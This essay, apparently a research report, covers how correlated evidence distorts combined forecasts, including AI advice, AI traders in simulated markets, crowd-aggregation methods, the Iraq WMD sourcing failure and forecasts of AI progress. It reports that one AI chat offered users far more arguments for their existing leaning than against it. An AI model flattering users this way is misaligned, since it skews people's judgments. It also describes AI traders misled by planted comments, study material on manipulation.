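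A larger experiment also found convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, including stock-market forecasting, and asked which way they were leaning. Some of them then chatted with an AI, which offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, chatting brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected people to move further apart. Chatting also made people more confident and raised their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, so much of this convergence may have been towards better answers. The experiment didn't test whether the errors that remained were more alike.

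People often ignore AI advice, which limits how far their judgments can converge. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of decisions, mostly about medical images and online text rather than future events. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Their reluctance to switch made them less accurate than they could have been, but kept their judgments more independent.

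People and AI made some of the same mistakes even when the people hadn't seen the AI's answers, probably because some cases mislead both. When the AI was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer still agreed with the AI 53% of the time.

Asking several models may make their advice harder to resist. In experiments reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people relied too heavily on unanimous panels of AI advisers, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Recent models often give nearly the same forecast, so someone who checks one against two others will often find a consensus that adds little evidence.

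### AI traders in simulated markets

A market price combines traders' forecasts, so AI traders could distort it by copying one another or by separately making the same mistake. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested for copying in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*. They repeated Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four language models.

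An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Traders acted one after another, and each had a private signal about the value that was correct 70% of the time. They could also see the price and the earlier trades. A trader who ignored the signal and followed the earlier trades was herding.

The AI traders acted on their own signals in 61% of decisions in one version and 97% in the other, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The AI traders never herded, and when they ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

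The AI traders acted independently at least partly because they mistakenly ignored what they could have learned from other traders' actions. In one session, the price had fallen from 50 to 15.52 after a run of sales. An AI trader with a bad signal reasoned that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, valued it at 30 and bought, ignoring what the earlier sales implied about other traders' signals. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from their own signal alone. In the second version, following the crowd would have been profitable in 37% of decisions, but the AI traders never did so in those cases.

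Hansen and Lee gave every trader a separate signal and left the dangers of a common model for other research, but one of their variations illustrates the problem. When they used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 was unaffected. If every trader in the market had used Claude 3.5, they would all have made the same mistake without herding in the experiment's sense.

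In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested for shared mistakes directly by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios and removing the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. What remained of the trades was correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. However many such models were averaged, about half of a single model's variance would remain, so together they are worth at most about two independent models. The trend with capability is less certain than the reported p-values suggest, because the 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models.

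In the next experiment, copies of one model traded in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The AI traders could see an accurate estimate of the asset's value, and the more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to that value. In a second test, every AI trader also read the same eight comments claiming the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

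The comments gave the models explicit instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the test is more like a coordinated deception than an ordinary run of bad news. The comparison also favors the random traders, who couldn't be misled because they read nothing. Human traders might have believed the comments too.

AI traders can also pool what they know when each has different information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), groups of three agents received separate clues to a yes/no question and traded in an experimental prediction market. The median probability on the correct outcome was almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in a harder one, and only 0.5 in the hardest, which required more steps of reasoning about what the other traders knew. Newer models did better on every version except the hardest, where they tended to settle near 0.5 instead of being confidently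 wrong.

That experiment gave agents information that no other trader had, but agents that search the same news may have little such information. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors.

### Warnings and live markets

Financial authorities have warned for some time about firms using the same models. According to Hansen and Lee, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated. Liu, who discussed their paper at a central-bank conference, called it a "widely shared concern" that AI could lead to herding and herding to instability. None of the three was stating the Federal Reserve's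 official position, and Hansen and Lee call their conclusions about real markets speculative.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, also treats correlated trading as a plausible risk and notes that the field lacks studies of AI agents' impact on markets at scale.

AI agents already have access to real markets. Robinhood, a large American trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts, as Galanis notes. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models search the web and trade on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. But access alone doesn't establish how much of the trading AI agents do or whether they have moved prices.

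Researchers can look for such effects, for example by measuring how closely traders' positions move together. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) had applied these methods to live trading by AI agents or recorded agents at different firms coordinating in a live market.

Trading records alone wouldn't show whether consulting the same model leads people to forecast alike. Two traders may buy the same contract because they consulted the same model, because they read the same news, or because they separately reached the right conclusion. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know which model, if any, each trader consulted and what answer it gave.

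## Methods for getting more out of forecasters who share information

Forecasters who share information can improve on the simple average of their forecasts in two ways. Someone can correct the average by estimating how much of it comes from what everyone knows, or the group can obtain evidence that its members don't already share. Correcting the average takes little effort, but it can only recover knowledge that someone in the group already has.

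### Asking people what the others will say

In the earlier example of 100 analysts who had all read one poll, anyone who knew the poll result could work out what the private sources showed. But an outsider often doesn't know what the group has read. To work without that knowledge, Palley and Soll also ask each person to predict the average forecast of the others. Their method, called pivoting, compares these predictions with the people's own forecasts.

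Call the poll result S and the truth θ. Each analyst gives equal weight to the poll and to one private source. In a large group the private errors cancel, so the mean forecast F is halfway between the poll and the truth:

F = (S + θ)/2

To predict the others' average, an analyst reasons that they have also combined the poll with private sources. The analyst hasn't seen those sources but expects them to centre on the truth, and the analyst's best guess of the truth is their own forecast. The prediction is therefore halfway between the poll and that forecast. Averaged over the group, the predictions come to

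M = (S + F)/2

Subtracting gives F − M = (F − S)/2, so 2(F − M) is the distance from the poll to the mean forecast. The truth is the same distance again on the far side of F:

F + 2(F − M) = θ

If the poll shows 52 and the truth is 50, then F is 51, M is 51.5, and the formula gives 51 − 1 = 50. The formula returns exactly the average of the analysts' private sources. With 100 analysts, that average typically misses by 0.1 points, compared with 0.5 for the plain average of their forecasts.

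The multiplier is 2 only because these analysts trust both sources equally. Rilling (2024) shows in *Neutral Pivoting* that the general multiplier is 1/(pw), where p is the share of people who have private information and w is the weight they put on it. If only half of the analysts had a private source, the right multiplier would be 4. An outsider rarely knows p or w, so Palley and Soll also offer a cautious version with a multiplier of 1, which would remove half of the poll's error in the example. Rilling recommends 2 as a default and proves that, in a large crowd, it is the largest multiplier that gives an expected squared error no higher than the plain mean's for any p and w.

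The proof assumes that people know which evidence is common and reason well about how others will use it. If all the analysts overestimate the others' average forecast by half a point, the corrected forecast comes out a full point too low, twice the typical error that the method was meant to remove.

Rilling compared the plain mean with both multipliers on twelve existing data sets, some of them Palley and Soll's. The table shows how much the root mean square error fell in nine of the twelve.

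| Task | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, everyone sees some private flips | 29% | 30% |
| Biased coins, some people see private flips | 16% | 27% |
| Biased coins, informed people all see the same extra flips | 8% | 8% |
| General knowledge, easiest questions | 14% | 25% |
| General knowledge, hardest questions | 4% | 8% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
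| College basketball, round of 16 | 2% | 3% |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 1% | 1% |

Pivoting worked best on the coin task, which the experimenters had designed to match the theory. It helped much less on basketball, the only real forecasting task of the twelve. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the basketball forecasters barely beat chance, with an average Brier score of 0.232, so they probably had little private knowledge to recover. None of the tasks involved politics.

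The best multiplier, which could be known only in hindsight, ranged from 1.5 for one set of coins to 7.8 for groceries and was above 5 in half of the data sets. Values that high could mean that private information carried little weight in those groups, or that people answered the second question badly.

*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) describes a method that does not use the multiplier. It finds the share of people whose predictions of the others' average forecast turn out too high. If that share is 20%, the method's estimate is the value that 20% of the group's own forecasts exceed. On the coin data, this method beat the others Peker tried for groups of more than 30 people. In Rilling's comparison, it came first on four of the twelve data sets, and a pivot with a multiplier of 2 came first on the other eight.

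### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) apply a similar idea to questions with a fixed set of answers. They ask people to answer and to predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state, but a minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. Suppose 60% vote yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" then gets 40% of the vote against a predicted 25%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and when people are asked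 whether it is, "yes" gets more votes than predicted, so the method keeps the majority's answer.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

The art questions are the closest to a shared blind spot in forecasting. People who can't identify a painting reasonably assume that it is cheap, because most paintings are. When they vote, this shared knowledge is counted once for each voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

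Later results are less impressive. Lehmann reports that a 2022 study by Wilkening and others replicated the original findings but found no significant improvement over majority voting. In three other studies that Lehmann describes, the method did little better than simpler ones, and participants performed barely better than guessing. Lehmann also considers majority voting a weak benchmark, since few specialists would combine forecasts that way.

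The method may also work less well for elections. Somebody in a large crowd knows the capital of Pennsylvania, but there may be no informed minority on an election that hasn't happened yet. The method picks an answer but doesn't give a probability. In the survey of experts before the Brexit vote, 87% expected Remain to win. The method would have chosen Leave only if those experts had, on average, expected more than 87% of their colleagues to say Remain.

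### Extremising

Extremising means pushing an average probability away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. Unlike pivoting, it needs no second question.

Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that raises its chance to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who had both would multiply the odds twice, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two forecasts is 70%, which is too low because neither forecaster has seen the other's evidence. But if both had read the same article, the right forecast would be 70%, and a forecast of 84% would be overconfident.

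*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows how the right amount of extremising depends on the overlap in what forecasters know. In the example, a forecaster who misjudges the overlap and says 70% when the evidence supports 84%, or the reverse, worsens their expected Brier score by about 0.02. With ten forecasters the error can be much larger, because the evidence would justify more than 99.9% if each had a separate piece of this strength, but still only 70% if they had all read the same article.

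Double counting may partly explain the timid average, since all the forecasters start from the same even odds. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that the average is also timid because it has to trade off how much of each person's private information it leaves out.

Pivoting and extremising can move a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose the shared evidence points to 80% and the private evidence to 60%, with equal weights. The mean forecast is 70% and the mean prediction of others' forecasts is 75%. Pivoting moves the forecast away from the shared evidence, to 60%, while extremising moves it above 70%. In Palley and Soll's coin study, pivoting helped most for coins that were nearly fair, whereas extremising should help most for coins that nearly always land the same way.

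Satopää and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Mellers and others in which extremising improved combined forecasts of international events. But it would have made the Brexit forecasts worse. The methods that Fisher and Shorrocks collected gave Remain an average chance of 66.5%. Multiplying the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by √3, a common formula, would have raised that chance to 77% and the Brier score from 0.44 to 0.59. We can't tell from one result whether 77% was unreasonable, but forecasters who had mostly read the same polls had little reason to become more confident because they agreed.

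### Tests of these corrections on language models

Results conflict on whether extremising helps. *AIA Forecaster* reports that Platt scaling, a form of extremising, brought its system's averaged forecasts level with superforecasters. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), multiplying the log-odds by √3 made averaged forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Douven compared the plain mean with an average of log-odds, which tends to give more extreme results. For ten models from large providers, on questions settled after their training, the plain mean scored 0.312 and the log-odds average 0.360.

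The results of these tests probably depend less on the models' evidence than on how confident each model was initially. If a model habitually gives 65% when it should give 75%, extremising helps even if every run used the same pages. Douven's models were overconfident, since their average did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and pushing their forecasts further from 50% could only make them more so. Anyone with a few hundred settled questions can check whether a model is underconfident or overconfident before choosing a correction.

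In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the surprisingly popular rule on language models. They calculated how often each model's answers had occurred together with the others' across a whole set of questions, instead of asking the models to predict one another's answers. In a simulation of four models choosing between two options, majority voting was right 85% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 80%. An inverted rule, which compares the votes with those expected if the models had given different answers, was right 90% of the time. On three real data sets, the inverted rule beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. Only one of these data sets involved a prediction, about which women would drop out of a telephone health programme in India.

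Ai and colleagues prove that majority voting has an advantage over the surprisingly popular rule when models err independently given the right answer. That assumption excludes the shared mistakes the rule was designed to fix, although Ai and colleagues relax it in an appendix. In a harder test, they used exam questions on which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17% of these questions right, and the inverted surprisingly popular rule got 19%. Even the best of their methods, which weights models by estimated accuracy, got only 25% right.

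Pivoting may help little when one model answers the same question many times without searching. The runs have almost no private information, so F and M would be nearly equal, and recovering anything from the gap would take a very large multiplier.

### Protecting and dividing the evidence

Recording forecasts before any discussion stops people from discarding evidence they already have, though it adds no new evidence. In the Estimize experiment, the best test of this, blind forecasts produced the more accurate consensus more than half the time.

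Discussion can still be useful afterwards if the groups stay separate. Stafford reports that in a laboratory version of the Buenos Aires experiment, the average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people at the original event. When asked how they had reached their answers, participants most often said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. Members of one group may talk each other into a mistake, but another group has no reason to make the same one unless both started with it.

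A manager can also give people different things to read. Suppose 100 equally good, independent sources each typically miss by 1 point, and 20 forecasters have time for five sources each. If all 20 read the same five, each forecaster typically misses by 0.45 points, and so does their average. If each reads a different five, each forecaster is as accurate as before, but the average typically misses by only 0.1 points. When the forecasts are probabilities, this is also when extremising the average makes sense.

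People who hold different evidence often fail to pool it when they talk. In *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, Tausczik and Boons describe the shared information bias, well known from research on small groups, in which members concentrate on the facts they all have. A sensible precaution is to ask everyone to write down a forecast and the evidence for it before the meeting. Schneider and Schramm tried dividing evidence among language models, but the results were inconclusive.

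### Choosing members who make different mistakes

A weaker forecaster can still improve a group by making different mistakes, but measuring how correlated forecasters' errors are takes many shared questions. After 30, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.27, which is too wide for choosing among many candidates. For probability forecasts, a low correlation may also just reflect overconfidence.

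Douven's weighted combination of 15 models gave nine of them negative weights, so a high probability from one of those nine lowered the combined forecast. In a separate search for simple formulas, all 50 runs used three of the weakest models along with the strongest. Douven takes this as evidence that the weak models' errors were informative. The weighted combination had a much better average score than the plain mean, but it was closer to the outcome on only 46 of the 94 test questions. Its advantage came from large gains on a minority of questions, so it is hard to know whether the same weights would work on new ones.

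### The French trader's private polls

Collecting new data is the most direct way to reduce a shared error. Suppose the existing polls of a race share an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a new method has an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 4 points. Combining them with the best weights reduces the standard deviation of the error to 2.4 points.

The best-known recent attempt was by a French trader who used Polymarket to bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump in 2024. The trader, who called himself Théo, told The Wall Street Journal that ordinary polls missed Trump supporters who didn't want to admit their choice. He preferred polls that ask people how they expect their neighbours to vote. A few public polls that September asked people about both their own vote and their neighbours' votes, and Kamala Harris did several points worse on the question about neighbours.

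Théo said he had paid a major polling company to run surveys of this kind, and that the results strongly favoured Trump. He also emailed the newspaper's reporter before the election to predict that Trump would win the popular vote and most of the swing states. Trump won the popular vote and all seven swing states. Later estimates put Théo's profit at about $85 million.

Théo's bets, emailed predictions and profit are well documented, but he declined to name the company that ran his private polls or release the results, citing his agreement with the company. Outsiders therefore can't check how many people answered, how the company worded the question, or how Théo turned the answers into a forecast.

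Asking poll respondents how their neighbours will vote could bring in evidence that ordinary polls miss, because people who answer polls know some people who don't. This could help even if nobody is embarrassed about their own choice. But the errors wouldn't be fully independent of those in ordinary polls, because the same people answer both questions. People may also misjudge their neighbours, and Trafalgar Group, which asked about neighbours in 2016, overestimated Trump's support.

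Théo's win is only weak evidence for the method. Polymarket gave Trump about a 60% chance on the eve of the election. If that was right, a trader with worthless polls that happened to favour Trump would have won about 60% of the time. Suppose a good method would have picked the winner 90% of the time. The win is then 1.5 times as likely if the method is good as if it is worthless, which should raise a sceptic's confidence in the method from 20% to about 27%. Winning in several states adds little more evidence, because polling errors are correlated across states.

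Selection weakens the evidence further. If ten traders had each commissioned a worthless poll and five had bet on each candidate, five would have won, and the press would have written about those five. Polls had also underestimated Trump in 2016 and 2020, and a trader who assumed they would do so again in 2024 would have made the same winning bet without paying for a poll.

A real test would require asking both questions in many races and publishing the answers before the results. It would need to include elections in which the polls underestimated Democrats, such as the 2026 midterms, because a question that merely shifts the estimate a few points toward Republicans would look accurate in 2024 but be wrong in those elections.

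### What the methods cost and how well they have done

| Method | Extra cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pivoting | One more question per person | Large gains on coins, 1% to 3% on basketball |
| Surprisingly popular answer | One more question per person | Good on 490 factual and judgment questions, weaker in later studies |
| Extremising | Almost none, given a past record | Helped in some forecasting tests and harmed in others |
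| Forecasts recorded before discussion | Almost none | A randomised experiment on real earnings forecasts |
| Different evidence for each forecaster | Planning, and enough useful sources | Clear in theory, inconclusive in its test on language models |
| Members with dissimilar errors | A long record of shared questions | Small or uncertain gains |
| Original data | Roughly $5,000 to $100,000 for one state poll | One profitable case with unpublished data |

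Researchers have tested the statistical corrections far more often, mainly because a second question is easy to add and trivia questions have known answers, but those tests provide little evidence about elections. Recording forecasts before discussion has the best combination of ease and relevant evidence, though it can't help forecasters who have no private information to preserve.

Of these methods, gathering new data has the weakest record of success, but there is the strongest reason to expect it to work when the whole group is missing something. For example, people forecasting Wisconsin in 2016 may have had very little private knowledge that a second question could have revealed.

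## Relying on AI forecasts in strategic decisions

Suppose a company wants to know whether its main supplier will fail next year. At first, it treats failure and survival as equally likely. It then asks three AI models, and each estimates the risk of failure at 10%.

Three AI models might each estimate a 10% risk, which is odds of 1 to 9. If each model has separate evidence, the odds multiply to 1 to 729, a risk of about 0.14%. If all three rely on the same evidence, the risk stays at 10%.

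A standby supplier would cost 1 and prevent a loss of 50, so it is worth paying for if the risk is above 2%. The same three answers from the models imply a risk of 10% if the models share their evidence and 0.14% if their evidence is separate. Without the standby, the expected loss is 5 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, so the company should pay for it only if the models share their evidence.

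Most real cases lie between fully shared and fully independent evidence. If each model's evidence behaves like a normally distributed signal, the combined log-odds equal one model's log-odds multiplied by the effective number of forecasters.

| Correlation between the models' evidence | Independent sources they are worth | Combined risk | Does the standby pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.14% | No |
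| 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.9% | No |
| 0.35 | 1.8 | 2.0% | About break-even |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.6% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 7.3% | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | Yes |

(This is the correlation between the models' evidence given the outcome. It isn't the 0.77 that Spiro measured between models' errors, which could arise even if the models had separate evidence.)

The company needs only a rough estimate of the correlation. If it thinks the evidence is either all shared or all separate, the standby is worth having when the chance that the evidence is shared is at least 19%. Mistaking shared evidence for separate evidence has an expected cost of 4, compared with 0.93 for the opposite mistake.

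If 10% of similar suppliers fail every year and the models simply repeated that base rate, their forecasts add no evidence, and the risk is still 10% however many models agree.

Someone who averages the three answers gets 10% and avoids the worst mistake. The greater danger is that decision makers often go on to treat the matter as settled because three models agree.

### How one source came to look like several

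In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a formal summary for policymakers, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier assessments, they had said only that Iraq could have them. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no sign of the mobile factories the agencies had described.

In *Case Study: Iraq*, the presidential WMD Commission (2005) traced the change of view largely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on the results, but refused to let American officials see him. Three other people seemed to confirm his story.

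| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA recalled them as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | Took back the claim in October 2003 |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress | 1 | A US agency had issued a fabrication notice in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | "Proved problematic", according to the Commission |

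The estimate attributed the judgment to "multiple sensitive sources". That was literally true, but readers could not tell that nearly all the reporting came from one man. Suppose a policymaker starts from even odds and takes each source as 3-to-1 evidence. The chance that the weapons exist is then 98.8% with four independent sources, but 75% with only one.

The short intelligence articles the President received every morning added to the impression through repetition. The Commission observed that a "daily drumbeat" of such articles seems to confirm a claim even when they all have the same source.

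In December 2000, analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq was producing biological agents, but warned that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, analysts relying on the same man had dropped that warning and wrote that Iraq "continues to produce" the agents.

Nobody fully checked Curveball because each office thought somebody else had the job or that other evidence existed. The military service that distributed the reports considered itself a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts. The analysts could judge whether his account was technically plausible, but not whether he had seen what he described. In the autumn of 2002, a foreign official warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there were other streams of reporting and could not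 imagine that Curveball was "it".

Analysts used the Iraqi National Congress source's claim again two months after the fabrication notice about him, because nobody had recalled the original report. Secretary of State Colin Powell then relied on the same four people in his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* quotes the passage in which Powell described an eyewitness and then presented a second, third and fourth source as corroboration. Nobody had told him that one of the four had been discredited almost a year earlier.

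Other major intelligence services also thought that Iraq had illegal weapons, but their agreement was less reassuring than it looked because at least one service besides Curveball's handlers was receiving his reports.

Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so analysts reasonably suspected that it was doing so again. This shared theory made the weak evidence more persuasive, and over time they began to treat contrary evidence as proof of concealment. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile units used, some analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The Commission faulted the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, but not for the original suspicion.

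AI forecasters could reproduce several of these steps without anyone lying. If three models search the web and all find articles that repeat one news agency story, their forecasts may look like three independent confirmations. Investigators could at least trace the Iraqi reports to named or codenamed people. A model's search results can also be traced, but what it learned from its training text mostly can't.

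### Companies and rivals that consult similar models

Spiro writes that by 2024 people were widely using language models for forecasting and decision support in finance, policy analysis and science. If most of them consult one of three to five major models, many decision makers may share only a handful of separate views. Spiro worries more about settings where people treat a model's answer as authoritative than about experienced forecasters.

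Csaszar and colleagues found in their venture tournament that the best models ranked projects far better than managers did. They suggest that if many companies adopt such models, foresight may become a commodity, and companies will then compete on private data, on how they frame a problem, and on how well they act on a forecast. They also cite a 2024 study in which a model's ratings of start-ups had a 52% correlation with those of venture capitalists. They note that nobody can tell whether such agreement reflects skill or shared bias without knowing how the start-ups turned out.

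Even an accurate forecast gives bidders no advantage over each other if they all use it. Suppose a model correctly values a start-up at £10 million, while investors without the model think it is worth £7 million. If only one buyer consults the model, that buyer can pay a little over £7 million and keep most of the difference. If every bidder consults it, they bid the price up to about £10 million, and the winner gains almost nothing.

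If the model's valuation is £3 million too high, the winner pays about £13 million for something worth £10 million. The losing bids may also reassure the winner, since several rivals were willing to pay nearly as much, but those rivals used the same model, so their bids are not independent evidence of the value.

A company that relies on a public model becomes easier to predict. A rival can ask the same model the same question and get a fair idea of the company's forecast. The rival can then prepare for the company's likely decision, or bet against that decision if it has better evidence.

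Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) proposes combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. The company has a commercial interest in this proposal. The combination adds less if superforecasters start from a model's answer instead of writing down their own forecasts first, because they contribute less separate evidence.

### Did forecasters share a blind spot about AI progress?

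Some policy advice now depends directly on forecasts of AI progress. People make most of these forecasts, so this example is mainly about shared information, but the same problems would arise if AI models made them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts from a tournament held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI and other risks. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores language models actually reached on three benchmarks.

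| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Language models improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise could explain all three of these failures. If the three results had been independent, the chance of all three would have been about 2.3% by the experts' figures and 0.13% by the superforecasters'. If fast progress tends to produce all three together, the chances could have been as high as 21% and 7%. The results are therefore moderate evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI in 2022 and only weak evidence against the experts'.

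Calling the error a blind spot also requires some sign that people could have done better at the time. The experts' figures are one such sign, because they were two to three and a half times as high as the superforecasters', and the superforecasters could have moved towards them. The two groups erred in the same direction, but this is less informative than it seems because the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, and the groups may have influenced each other.

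More recent forecasts have a similar problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a newly tested model reached 3.1 hours. Measured in doublings, that was nearly 90% of the growth the experts expected by the end of December.

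One new model is a single event, and progress on this measure comes in jumps. But three quite different groups had nearly the same median forecast, and despite this agreement, all three medians seem likely to have been too low.

Experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. On a scale of technological impact that goes up to 10, the average rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters in nine months. Forecasters who fully use their evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long series of increases would suggest that they had been reacting too slowly. A single increase is not enough to show this, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

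A shared underestimate of short-term progress therefore seems likely. That doesn't mean forecasts of more distant events are wrong by a similar amount, and nobody can score those yet. The median expert in the same survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming the panel does agree, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

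### Many short forecasts and one report

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a harder milestone than the panel's and more than twenty years earlier. They call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

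They say the biggest single reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

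In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Unlike the Iraq estimate, the report is open about the limits of what could be published, but outsiders can check only part of the assessment, and anyone who relies on it still depends on METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

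Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates.

| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating research skill | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much AI speeds up staff | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of automated tasks | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating speed-up per point of capability | Self-reports, or an assumption instead | July or December 2027 |
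| A simple model by Tom Davidson | An assumed self-reinforcing loop in AI software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, filtered | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Six methods give dates within about 16 months of one another, but their inputs overlap. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic employees used emoji to report how much the latest model had sped up their work. The self-reports are probably these polls. If so, at least four of the six methods depend on evidence from one company, and an error in that evidence could shift most of the dates.

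Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their original method relied on METR's measurements of task length and had "huge weaknesses". They added methods based on AI companies' revenue and the speed-up of software engineers. Revenue is a separate source of evidence, since an error in METR's tests wouldn't affect it.

Other forecasters responded to the same report. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards shorter timelines if we take METR's findings at face value. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists more people who were reconsidering, and thinks that some were overreacting while others should have changed their minds months earlier. When several people shorten their forecasts because of one report, their agreement shows how persuasive they found it, but shouldn't be counted as several separate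 pieces of evidence that the report is correct.

Even the early checks on METR's findings overlapped. Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed them, then had second thoughts. Both that explainer and one by Ajeya Cotra used the poll figures and assumed that the computing power available for experiments had grown no faster than usual. Tadepalli also mentions that, with AI help, the explainer took eight hours instead of a full working week. If other commentators use similar AI models to help them read the same report, their interpretations could overlap further.

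### Could the short forecasts share the opposite error?

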